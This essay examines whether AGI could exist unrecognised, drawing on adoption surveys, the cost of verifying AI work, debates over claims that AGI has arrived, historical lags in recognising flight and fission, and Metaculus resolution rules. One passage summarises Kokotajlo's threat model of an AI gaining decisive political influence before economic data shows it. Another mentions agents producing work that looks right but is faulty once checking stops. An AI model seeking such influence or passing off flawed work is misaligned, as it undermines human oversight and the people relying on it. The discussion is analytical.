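McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This result fits AI whose ability is going unused about as well as it fits AI that isn't able enough, because profit is a poor measure of ability. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition passes most of the savings to customers. The survey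 also counted any effect on profit, however small, so the 37 per cent could be gaining much more than before.

The US Census Bureau asks companies of all sizes whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of companies would be using AI in a little under five years. Since nearly four in five were not using even a chatbot for their business, most American companies have had no chance to find out what the newest models can do. The more natural explanation for the low share is that companies are not using AI's abilities, rather than that AI lacks them, though some owners will have tried AI and found it useless.

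Other surveys find much higher adoption but little use. Arpitrage's *AI: A Normal Technology?* cites one in which 69 per cent of firms used AI, but their executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while their employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. In a second survey, companies believed they had gained more from AI than their results showed. The researchers suspect that revenue takes time to catch up, but the companies may also be overestimating their gains. An hour and a half a week is too little to show what an AI could do in a job, and the gap between perceived gains and results is a reason not to rely on executives' estimates.

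### Young workers

*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by the Stanford University economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, compares workers by age and by how much of their occupation AI could do. It finds employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers, but no general loss of jobs.

If AI is the cause, employers are already using its ability, or at least expect to. The pattern would fit an AI that can do the tasks companies give to beginners but not the work of experienced staff, and so can't yet do most jobs. It would also fit a more able AI whose ability goes partly unused because companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. In the first case, the gap should spread to older workers only as the models improve. In the second, it should spread over time even if the models don't improve, as staff leave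 and companies don't replace them.

AI may not be the whole cause. Researchers have to judge which jobs are exposed to AI, and the answers are sensitive to their assumptions. Software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would hurt young programmers most even without AI.

### Mollick's overhang

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, argues in *The Overhang* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 are already enough to transform large parts of the economy, and can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". He calls the difference between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them the capability overhang.

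Mollick's evidence comes from his own projects. He had Astra turn *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977, into a three-dimensional game, so it had to decide what every place and monster looked like. Fable 5.1 reconstructed the Milan library of the novelist Umberto Eco from videos, photographs and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each placement as certain, a guess or unknown. When Mollick asked Astra for a trailer for his new book, it built an animated scene in Blender, a professional 3D program, and finished the film in 45 minutes. Mollick writes about AI for a living and had not known that Astra could use Blender, so most managers probably underestimate the models too.

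But a mistake in one of Mollick's projects, such as a troll that looks wrong, doesn't lose anyone money. Mollick says that the results have plenty of flaws, and that he chose the projects and knew the material well enough to see where the AI had gone wrong. A business would have to pay an expensive employee for that knowledge. The projects also show what the models achieved on tasks an enthusiast picked, while an employer needs to know how often they fail on tasks that customers pick.

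Narayanan and Kapoor reply by pointing to what they call the capability–reliability gap. A model may be capable of a task, meaning that it often succeeds, and still fail too often for anyone to hand the task over. On this account, the companies with low usage have correctly judged that an agent which gets one invoice in twenty wrong needs somebody to check all twenty.

Reliability is part of the ability to do a job, so if the reply is right, the capability date has not arrived. Mollick's claim is also weaker than the scenario needs, because a technology can transform large parts of the economy without being able to do most work, as the steam engine did.

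### The cost of checking

An employer who does not know that an AI is reliable will go on checking its work, just as they would check an unreliable one's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify AI's work will replace intelligence as the limit on growth. AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. The paper presents a theoretical model rather than measurements, but it explains how a much better AI could leave economic statistics nearly unchanged.

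Suppose that checking a piece of work takes 40 per cent as long as doing it, and that a person redoes whatever the AI got wrong. With an AI that fails 20 per cent of the time, the person spends 60 per cent as long as before. With one that fails 2 per cent of the time, the figure is 42 per cent. The second AI fails a tenth as often, but the office still needs 70 per cent of the staff it needed with the first. Most of the remaining labour is checking, which continues until the employer decides to stop it.

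In this scenario, the expected economic effect is missing because people are slow to recognise what the AI can do. That lag should be short for routine work, because checking the work produces evidence of how reliable the AI is. If an AI makes no mistakes in n independent tasks, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. An accounts department that checks 150 reports, which may take a month, and finds no errors can conclude that the rate is probably under 2 per cent. Ruling out a disaster rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a disaster. It is therefore plausible that people would hesitate for years before trusting an AI with surgery or bridge design, but not before trusting it with invoices.

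Catalini and colleagues also warn that companies under pressure to use AI may stop checking its work too early, and that the agents will then produce work that looks right but isn't. Measured output would rise while hidden faults piled up. This growth could lead people to believe that an AI can do work it can't.

### What AI companies earn

AI revenue should rise before productivity does, because customers pay for AI before they reorganise their work around it. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that the world pays people about $20 trillion a year for work that could be done remotely, and he treats AI revenue of that size as the sign that all of this work has been automated. In April 2025, he put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions, or about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading AI chip of the time. That is roughly what the world economy produces per person.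 Revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved greatly. He concluded that AI was not much more productive than a typical worker, and his median estimate was that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

Erdil's forecast depends on growth slowing down. When he extended Nvidia's sales at a constant rate of growth, they reached $20 trillion in seven to eight years, but he noted that they had lately been rising by a steady $80 billion or so a year. Sales have since risen faster. Fortune reported Nvidia sales of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106 per cent, an annualised increase of nearly $200 billion. If sales kept doubling every year, they would pass $20 trillion in a little under six years, around the date given by his constant-growth projection.

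Nvidia's sales, however, reflect what its customers expect AI to earn, and those expectations could be wrong. The $20 trillion threshold also depends on AI costing as much as the people it replaces. If competition drove the price down to 2 per cent of their wages, an AI doing all the world's remote work would earn $400 billion, little more than Nvidia's sales in 2026. Low revenue can therefore mean that AI does little work or that it does a great deal cheaply. In the second case, changes in the output and employment of AI's customers would reveal the work.

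### Quiet statistics until too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised a more basic doubt about economic data in his December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before the world economy speeds up.

Some set of AI abilities will make the economy grow faster after a delay, and some set will lead to the point of no return after another delay. The two sets and the two delays may differ, so anyone who expects both events at about the same time has to show that the abilities and delays match. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, all of which takes years. One very clever system might gain decisive political influence in much less time.

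An AI's work could also leave little trace in the economy if the AI is expensive or not for sale. A political faction could afford a system that advised it for a million dollars a day, with no visible effect on world output. Kokotajlo also imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is too expensive for nearly any job. In another of his scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI for themselves, and the economy does not grow faster because nobody can buy that AI.

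His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying on the analogy, and says the point of no return might just as well come when growth accelerates or years later.

The essay argues well against waiting for growth figures before taking AI seriously. It gives less support to the idea that an AI could automate most work without anyone noticing. The $10,000 system could not automate work at a reasonable cost, so statistics that showed no effect from it would be accurate. People who hoard a system know about it well, even though economists cannot see it. In Kokotajlo's scenario where the economy lags furthest behind AI, everybody is already alarmed because weaker AI systems have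 been making fortunes for years.

### What silence is worth as evidence

The strength of the evidence from a missing effect depends on which effect is missing. If an observer in 2034 thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI able to do most knowledge work went on sale in 2031, and AI does not yet do half of knowledge work, the observer should lower that probability only slightly. On Alexander's figures, such an AI would have had only a 25 per cent chance of reaching that share in three years, so the probability should fall to about 43 per cent. Whether AI has replaced workers is therefore weak evidence of what it can do.

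Smaller and earlier effects are much more informative. Bookkeeping for small businesses, translation and simple software need little official permission, customers can judge much of the result quickly, and new companies can sell these services without persuading existing ones to reorganise. If the observer thinks an able AI would have had a 90 per cent chance of clearly lowering prices or employment in at least one such field within three years, and none has changed, the probability that such an AI exists should drop to about 9 per cent.

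By 2026 the fields where adoption is easiest had begun to change. Pull requests had doubled at one company, and fewer young people worked in jobs exposed to AI. An AI able to do parts of many jobs would produce these effects, but so would a much more capable one in its first years. The two will look alike until somebody lets the AI do a whole job and stops checking its work. Economic data will not help detect a system that its developer has never offered for sale.

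## Dating AGI in hindsight

If test scores and economic data cannot show at the time whether an AI can do most work, historians may have to determine this later. They will know what happened next and can ask which systems made it possible. Some writers go further and argue that people can date AGI only in hindsight.

### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in "AGI is not a milestone", an essay that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) shared in May 2025. OpenAI had recently released o3, a model that could search the web and run programs while it reasoned. Some prominent commentators called o3 a kind of AGI, while others saw it as a modest improvement.

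The essay contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

They assume that no level of ability has special significance. They imagine a much better version of o3 that always finds the right web page and can download any program it needs. It would play chess better than any human by downloading a chess engine. It would arguably meet several definitions of AGI, yet it would still fail at many real tasks and could not learn a new skill from experience unless its makers retrained it. Whether it counts as AGI depends on which tasks and which people one has in mind.

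Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that an AI system's effects depend on its surroundings. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects. A model might know everything a medical researcher knows and still be unable to do the job, because nobody will let it run large experiments on patients. So when a company releases a model, nobody can know whether it will transform anything. They conclude that the label AGI can be meaningful only in retrospect, and that a company's claim to have built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

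Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument that nobody can date the onset of societal transformation in advance. This limits us to dating AGI in hindsight only if a system has to transform the world before it counts as AGI. A system can be capable without being used, just as a surgeon who loses her licence still knows how to operate. Whether a model could keep a company's accounts depends on the model, so the question has an answer on the day of release, even if nobody looks for it until years later.

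Even in hindsight, historians might not be able to date the arrival of AGI. If offices changed completely between 2030 and 2045, through dozens of models, thousands of harnesses and several new laws, historians would agree that the change happened, but they would still have to decide which model to credit. If no level of ability is special, they would have no obvious way to choose.

### The missing fire alarm

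Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar prediction in 2017 but drew the opposite practical lesson. His essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", describes an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

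Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, that people will be able to dispute every sign of it, and that respected scientists will still be calling it distant when somebody is about to build it.

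He once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered examples. One was scoring 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent score was between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months it had risen to about 70 per cent, still below the predicted limit but with half the margin.

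Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect that no event will persuade everybody that AGI has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the date is unimportant and that governments should concentrate on how AI spreads through the economy. Yudkowsky argues that work on safety has to start without agreement, because people who wait for it will wait until it is too late.

The disagreement is about what happens after a system becomes capable enough to count as AGI. Learning the date late matters little if AI can change the world only through decades of adoption, but it would be useless if a system could do irreversible harm within months. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that improves itself, though they point out that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability.

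Events since 2017 have partly contradicted Yudkowsky. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post, argues that he was wrong in at least one key respect, because ChatGPT gave people who had ignored AI a direct sense of where it was heading. One commenter describes a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how much people will react to dangers they can see. The post still says Yudkowsky was right to expect experts to keep disagreeing. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, AI executives were jointly calling for slower research by the autumn of 2026, even though they had not agreed on whether AGI existed.

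### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky also uses the history of aviation and nuclear physics to show that even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The same history shows how long others can take to accept an invention once it exists.

The Wright brothers made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds. They knew what they had done, and so did the five local people watching. In May 1904 they invited reporters to a field near Dayton, Ohio, but the engine ran badly, there was too little wind, and the reporters lost interest. On 5 October 1905, Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes.

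The brothers then stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for buyers, and hid the machine because they feared rivals would copy it. The magazine *Scientific American* doubted their story in January 1906 and accepted it that April, after writing to witnesses. Many Europeans remained sceptical until Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans, in France, on 8 August 1908.

Nuclear fission took about as long to recognise, but for a different reason. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium. They split some of the atoms but believed they had made elements heavier than uranium. That September, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but she did no experiment to check, and physicists ignored her. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for the supposed new elements.

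In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had split, and several laboratories confirmed it within weeks. In December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction and knew immediately that they had done so, but the public learned of the work only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

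| Ability | First existed | First understood by anyone | Wide acceptance | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | December 1903 | At once | August 1908 | About 4 years 8 months |
| Flight over 24 miles | October 1905 | At once | August 1908 | About 2 years 10 months |
| Splitting uranium | Spring 1934 | December 1938 | Early 1939 (physicists) | Over 4½ years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | December 1942 | At once | August 1945 | About 2 years 8 months |

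Even something very important can therefore go unrecognised for nearly five years. The people who achieved flight and the chain reaction kept the evidence from others, while those who achieved fission failed to recognise it themselves. Fermi's group assumed that a neutron could change a nucleus only slightly, and interpreted their results accordingly. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if its staff assumed that a model's best answers came from its training data.

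Each of these disputes ended with a test that was hard to argue with. Spectators at Le Mans saw an aeroplane turn in the air, and any laboratory with uranium and a source of neutrons could repeat the work on fission. People could then look back and say when the ability had first existed. There is no such test for an AI that improves gradually. If it does several hundred office tasks, a critic can reasonably ask about several hundred others. However, the Wrights could hide their aeroplane in a shed, while millions of people try new AI models soon after release, and far more people are looking for new abilities in AI than were looking for fission in 1934.

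One argument in aviation closely resembles the arguments about AI. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had built an aeroplane that crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. In 1914, the Smithsonian let Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over their patent, rebuild the machine, and he flew it for short distances. The Smithsonian then presented it as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a man in sustained flight. But Curtiss had altered the machine, and in 1942 the Smithsonian withdrew the claim. Similarly, if a 2028 model succeeds when tested with a 2031 harness, the success might be due to the newer harness.

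### People who say that AGI has arrived

Four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen was the lead author. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they look for ability in many fields and for more than superficial performance in each. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

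- basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- gold-medal results in academic olympiads, and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make either.

Chen and colleagues think that the leading models have passed the first two, and that this is enough. They answer objections by asking whether people would pass the same test. They respond to the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories, and to the objection that models have no bodies by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

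Chen and colleagues also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability and profitability, which nobody requires of an individual human before calling them intelligent. This is a fair point about intelligence, but a job does require reliability, so even if Chen and colleagues are right, a system able to automate most work could be years away.

Gary Marcus and the Italian professors Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied in *Nature* and then at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which in their view originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do so with new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything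 else. In a comparison, humans and language models often reached the same verdict on news sources, but the models gave confident answers even when there was little evidence, while people hesitated.

That overconfidence matters to employers because it would cause mistakes in real work. The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Limited ability would explain such a small effect, but slow adoption could too.

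Other claims set very different standards. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) emphasises the word "general". Earlier systems did the one thing they were trained for, while language models do a vast range of things. Sloan thinks nobody will ever know exactly when AGI arrived, but proposes OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 as the moment. He imagines showing the models of 2026 to the researchers who wrote it, and is sure they would call them AGI. If so, the models of 2026 meet the standards of 2020, but that doesn't show whether GPT-3 met them.

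Sloan says he hopes that declaring AGI achieved will make people judge the technology that already exists. He suspects that AI companies benefit from a goal that keeps receding, since they can always ask for more money and electricity to reach it.

The economics blogger Noah Smith goes further in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, and so can do mental tasks no human can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes. Yet he thinks AI may never be much better than people at judgement or taste, so by his own account today's AI is not a superintelligence in the usual sense. A bold headline attracts readers to a blog, but Smith also wants people to consider limits on AI autonomy, robots and fully automated AI production now, without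 waiting for AI to surpass humans at everything.

People in the industry have claimed for years that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, wrote in 2023 that it had arrived because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Marcus rejected the claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), recalling that a pioneer of the 1960s had apparently expected to solve computer vision in one summer. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, because Claude can code about as well as the company's top engineers.

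Jensen Huang's definition is less clear. In March 2026, he used the test of building a billion-dollar company, which came from his interviewer, the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. In September, Huang announced that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips, but he gave no definition. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such declaration.

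At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman said that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science. This is a prediction about what people will believe, so it would come true if most experts in 2028 dated AGI to Astra, even if they were wrong that Astra was AGI.

| Who | What has arrived | Standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
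| Sloan | AGI | One program does a vast range of things | 2020 |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | AGI | Does things it was not directly trained to do | By 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | AGI | Flexible competence of an individual human | By February 2026 |
| Smith | Superintelligence | Does mental tasks no human can | Before 2026 ended, no exact date |
| Brockman | AGI, probably | What people will say in a couple of years | About September 2026 |
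| Huang | AGI | None given with Astra | September 2026 |

### Replies to OpenAI and Nvidia

The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle games gave Astra its most striking score, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support Brockman's claim.

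Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester. He had been kinder about the model. In a post quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said several reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra explicitly built symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade.

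The researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it lacks a creative spark. This is a very demanding standard for automating work, since most employees also do only what a colleague could do.

Walsh believes that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, while Sloan believes that companies do better if AGI stays just out of reach. Both motives are plausible, so we can't predict from a company's financial interest whether it will claim to have reached AGI. OpenAI's own leaders have disagreed. Shortly before Brockman's briefing, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said that it was "sort of" here or at least close, and said that declaring it would have no significance.

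Altman said that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp" towards superintelligence than about whether they have reached AGI. If progress is continuous, historians with access to every model and record could still disagree by years about when AGI arrived, like Ord's hikers arguing about when they entered the cloud.

### The AI effect

Hofstadter observed that people stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit called the AI effect. Smith points out that the popular idea of intelligence a century ago probably included fast calculation and a good memory. Computers soon surpassed people at both, and the word came to mean whatever machines still could not do.

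Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay offers a more charitable explanation of why critics drop a test once a machine passes it. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, people learned something about computers, but also that chess does not require general intelligence, so critics who then dropped chess as a test were correcting a mistake.

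*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data even if the system can't reason about anything new. On this view, critics have good reason to ask for a new test each time a system passes one, because developers will have trained their models for the old test.

When critics reject a test that a machine has passed, the machine's other abilities can help show whether they are correcting a mistake or making an excuse. People expected a chess champion to be clever in other ways, and Deep Blue was not, so chess had been too easy a test. If a machine passes the test and also has the other abilities people expected, critics need a better reason to reject the result. It also helps to know when a criticism was first made. ARC Prize stated the limits of its test before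 Astra took it, so it did not change its standard afterwards.

Marcus is a harder case. With Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, he drew up a list of ten things an AI should be able to do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester objects that Marcus had earlier helped develop a different definition, based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, and that several items on the list look more like superintelligence. The screenplay certainly does, since very few well-educated adults could write one. But Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, so they did not invent it to exclude Astra.

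Standards for AGI can also be lowered. In an earlier post, Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He warned against lowering the standard to beating most untrained people most of the time so that technology companies could "prematurely declare victory". Musser similarly observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines to keep them apart, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

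The AI effect can delay use of the word AGI for much longer than recognition of an ability. A manager who believes bookkeeping never required intelligence will still notice that an AI is doing it. Within days of Astra's release, Marcus accepted that it was probably a genuine advance, but he did not accept that it was AGI. Surveys that measure only whether people think AGI exists could therefore show a long recognition lag among people who already know what the systems can do.

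### What would refute a claim of unrecognised AGI

Some claims are too vague to refute. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the claimant fills in the blanks in an expression like this:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the AI system, T is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is how performance is scored, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, training examples, time and tools. Changing any of these can change the answer.

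Suppose an office requires 95 per cent of its tasks to be done correctly, and a model fails only at tasks involving handwritten forms. The model passes if those tasks make up 4 per cent of the work, but the same model fails if they make up 6 per cent. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. Anyone claiming that a system is AGI can guard against this by stating how far the mix may vary, and an office manager already knows roughly what work comes in.

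The choice of definition can matter more than the mix of tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or the ability to learn new skills. Under definitions based on economic value, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

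Any of these definitions can make it clear whether an AI counts as AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind would require an AI to match the median human adult in all ten mental faculties they list, so an AI that fell short in one would not qualify. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives an overall score, and Kahn reports that GPT-5 got 57 per cent. Microsoft's 2023 contract with OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to check, but like revenue, they can stay low if a capable AI is sold cheaply.

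Walsh's eight-year-old could refute the claim that a model matches every human ability, but not the claim that it could do most office work. Sloan's position is harder to test, because under his rule, "if you find yourself parsing different flavors of generality, it's AGI", any objection that a model lacks some kind of generality counts as evidence that it is AGI.

The economist Basil Halperin, who told Roytburg that AGI had clearly not arrived, looks at real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge more. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors believed the AI companies' talk of 10 per cent growth, real rates would be near 10 per cent.

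They are far below that, though they have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin partly attributes to spending on data centres. Astra hardly moved them. He also cites a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this would suggest that investors were disappointed.

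Interest rates reflect what investors believe, so they cannot directly detect an AGI that investors have failed to recognise. Low rates are still some evidence that no AGI exists, because anyone who found out about one early could make a large profit by betting that rates would rise. That evidence is weaker if only a few people inside one company know about the AGI, or if nobody does.

Claims that name no system are the hardest to refute. One example could prove that some laboratory already has an AGI, but no number of failed tests could disprove it, because the AGI might be in another laboratory. A claim about a particular model is much easier to test. Someone could claim that Astra, with a harness costing no more than $1 million, can do the work of junior accountants at ten named companies for three months while making no more errors than the accountants. If a competent team tried this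 and Astra failed, the claim would be false. The claimant could blame the harness, but only by arguing for a larger budget than they first stated.

Historians could run the same test on a series of stored models to find the first one that passed, using only know-how from the period so as not to repeat Curtiss's mistake. This would date one ability under one standard, and people could still argue about whether to call it AGI.

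## What forecasting questions about AGI resolve on

People who run forecasting contests eventually have to score the forecasts, so they write resolution criteria that fix in advance what will count as AGI and which date will be recorded.

Some of the best-known forecasts of 2026 are more than 20 years apart, partly because they predict different events. Lee (2026) compares three of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended his annual *State of AI Report* in October with the prediction "AGI 2027". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2028, but for an "automated coder" that could take over programming in an AI laboratory. The median forecast from a panel of experts is 2050 for a demanding kind of AGI.

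Benaich is the only one who doesn't define AGI. He grades his own predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His rule is to grade a prediction on all its conditions, not just the easiest. His prediction "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so he can grade it only by his own opinion.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Many quoted forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The older of its two main questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened in January 2020. Metaculus originally called a system that met the question's criteria "an artificial general intelligence". It later changed the name to "weakly general AI" but kept the criteria.

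The other question, about the "first general AI system", is harder. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, reproduces its rules. Each question has four tests, and one system has to pass all four.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
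| Knowledge and common sense | 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average in a large set of questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming test at the first attempt |
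| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| People who could do it | Typical college-educated adults, easily | At least some people |

In a Turing test, judges talk with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind for chatbots.

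Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. This excludes a bundle of specialised programs, but probably not a single model trained on exactly these four tasks. It is also unclear how much of a model's harness counts as part of the system.

Metaculus seems to have made its AGI question slightly easier while people were forecasting it. The rules on Manifold require at least 75 per cent in every subject of the knowledge test as well as a 90 per cent average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026 that requires only the average.

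### "Devised, tested, and publicly announced"

The weakly general question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. This is looser than the question's title, which suggests that somebody has to build the system, test it and publish the results. If people disagree about whether a particular system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

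The question about the first general AI can also resolve by a vote. The question's author and two experts could decide that a system qualifies even if nobody had demonstrated it and its developer had made no claims about it.

If a system could pass the tests but nobody ran them, the weakly general question would stay open until the developer made a statement or a dispute led to a vote. This could take a while, since a company gains little by proving that its model can explore an old Atari game or pass for a human. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so there is no annual contest at which a model might happen to pass.

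If people instead discover later that an old system had qualified, the rules of both questions provide for backdating, which means resolving a question to the date its conditions were first met rather than the date somebody noticed. The backdating is only partial, because Metaculus would use the first date on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system "and its capabilities". If a laboratory kept a qualifying system secret for three years, the question would resolve to the date the laboratory disclosed it.

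The phrase "and its capabilities" can be read in two ways. In the invented timeline, the company began selling its 2028 model in 2029, and in 2031 a university group showed what the model could do. A question with this rule would resolve to 2029 rather than 2028 if a general description of the model is enough, and to 2031 if the description has to cover the abilities that met the criteria.

A system can be publicly described without being publicly available. If OpenAI credibly stated that a system like its unreleased mathematics model met all four criteria, the question could resolve even though outsiders had never tried the system.

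### The medians

On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI. Neither question had resolved, and the medians had moved considerably over the previous 14 months.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
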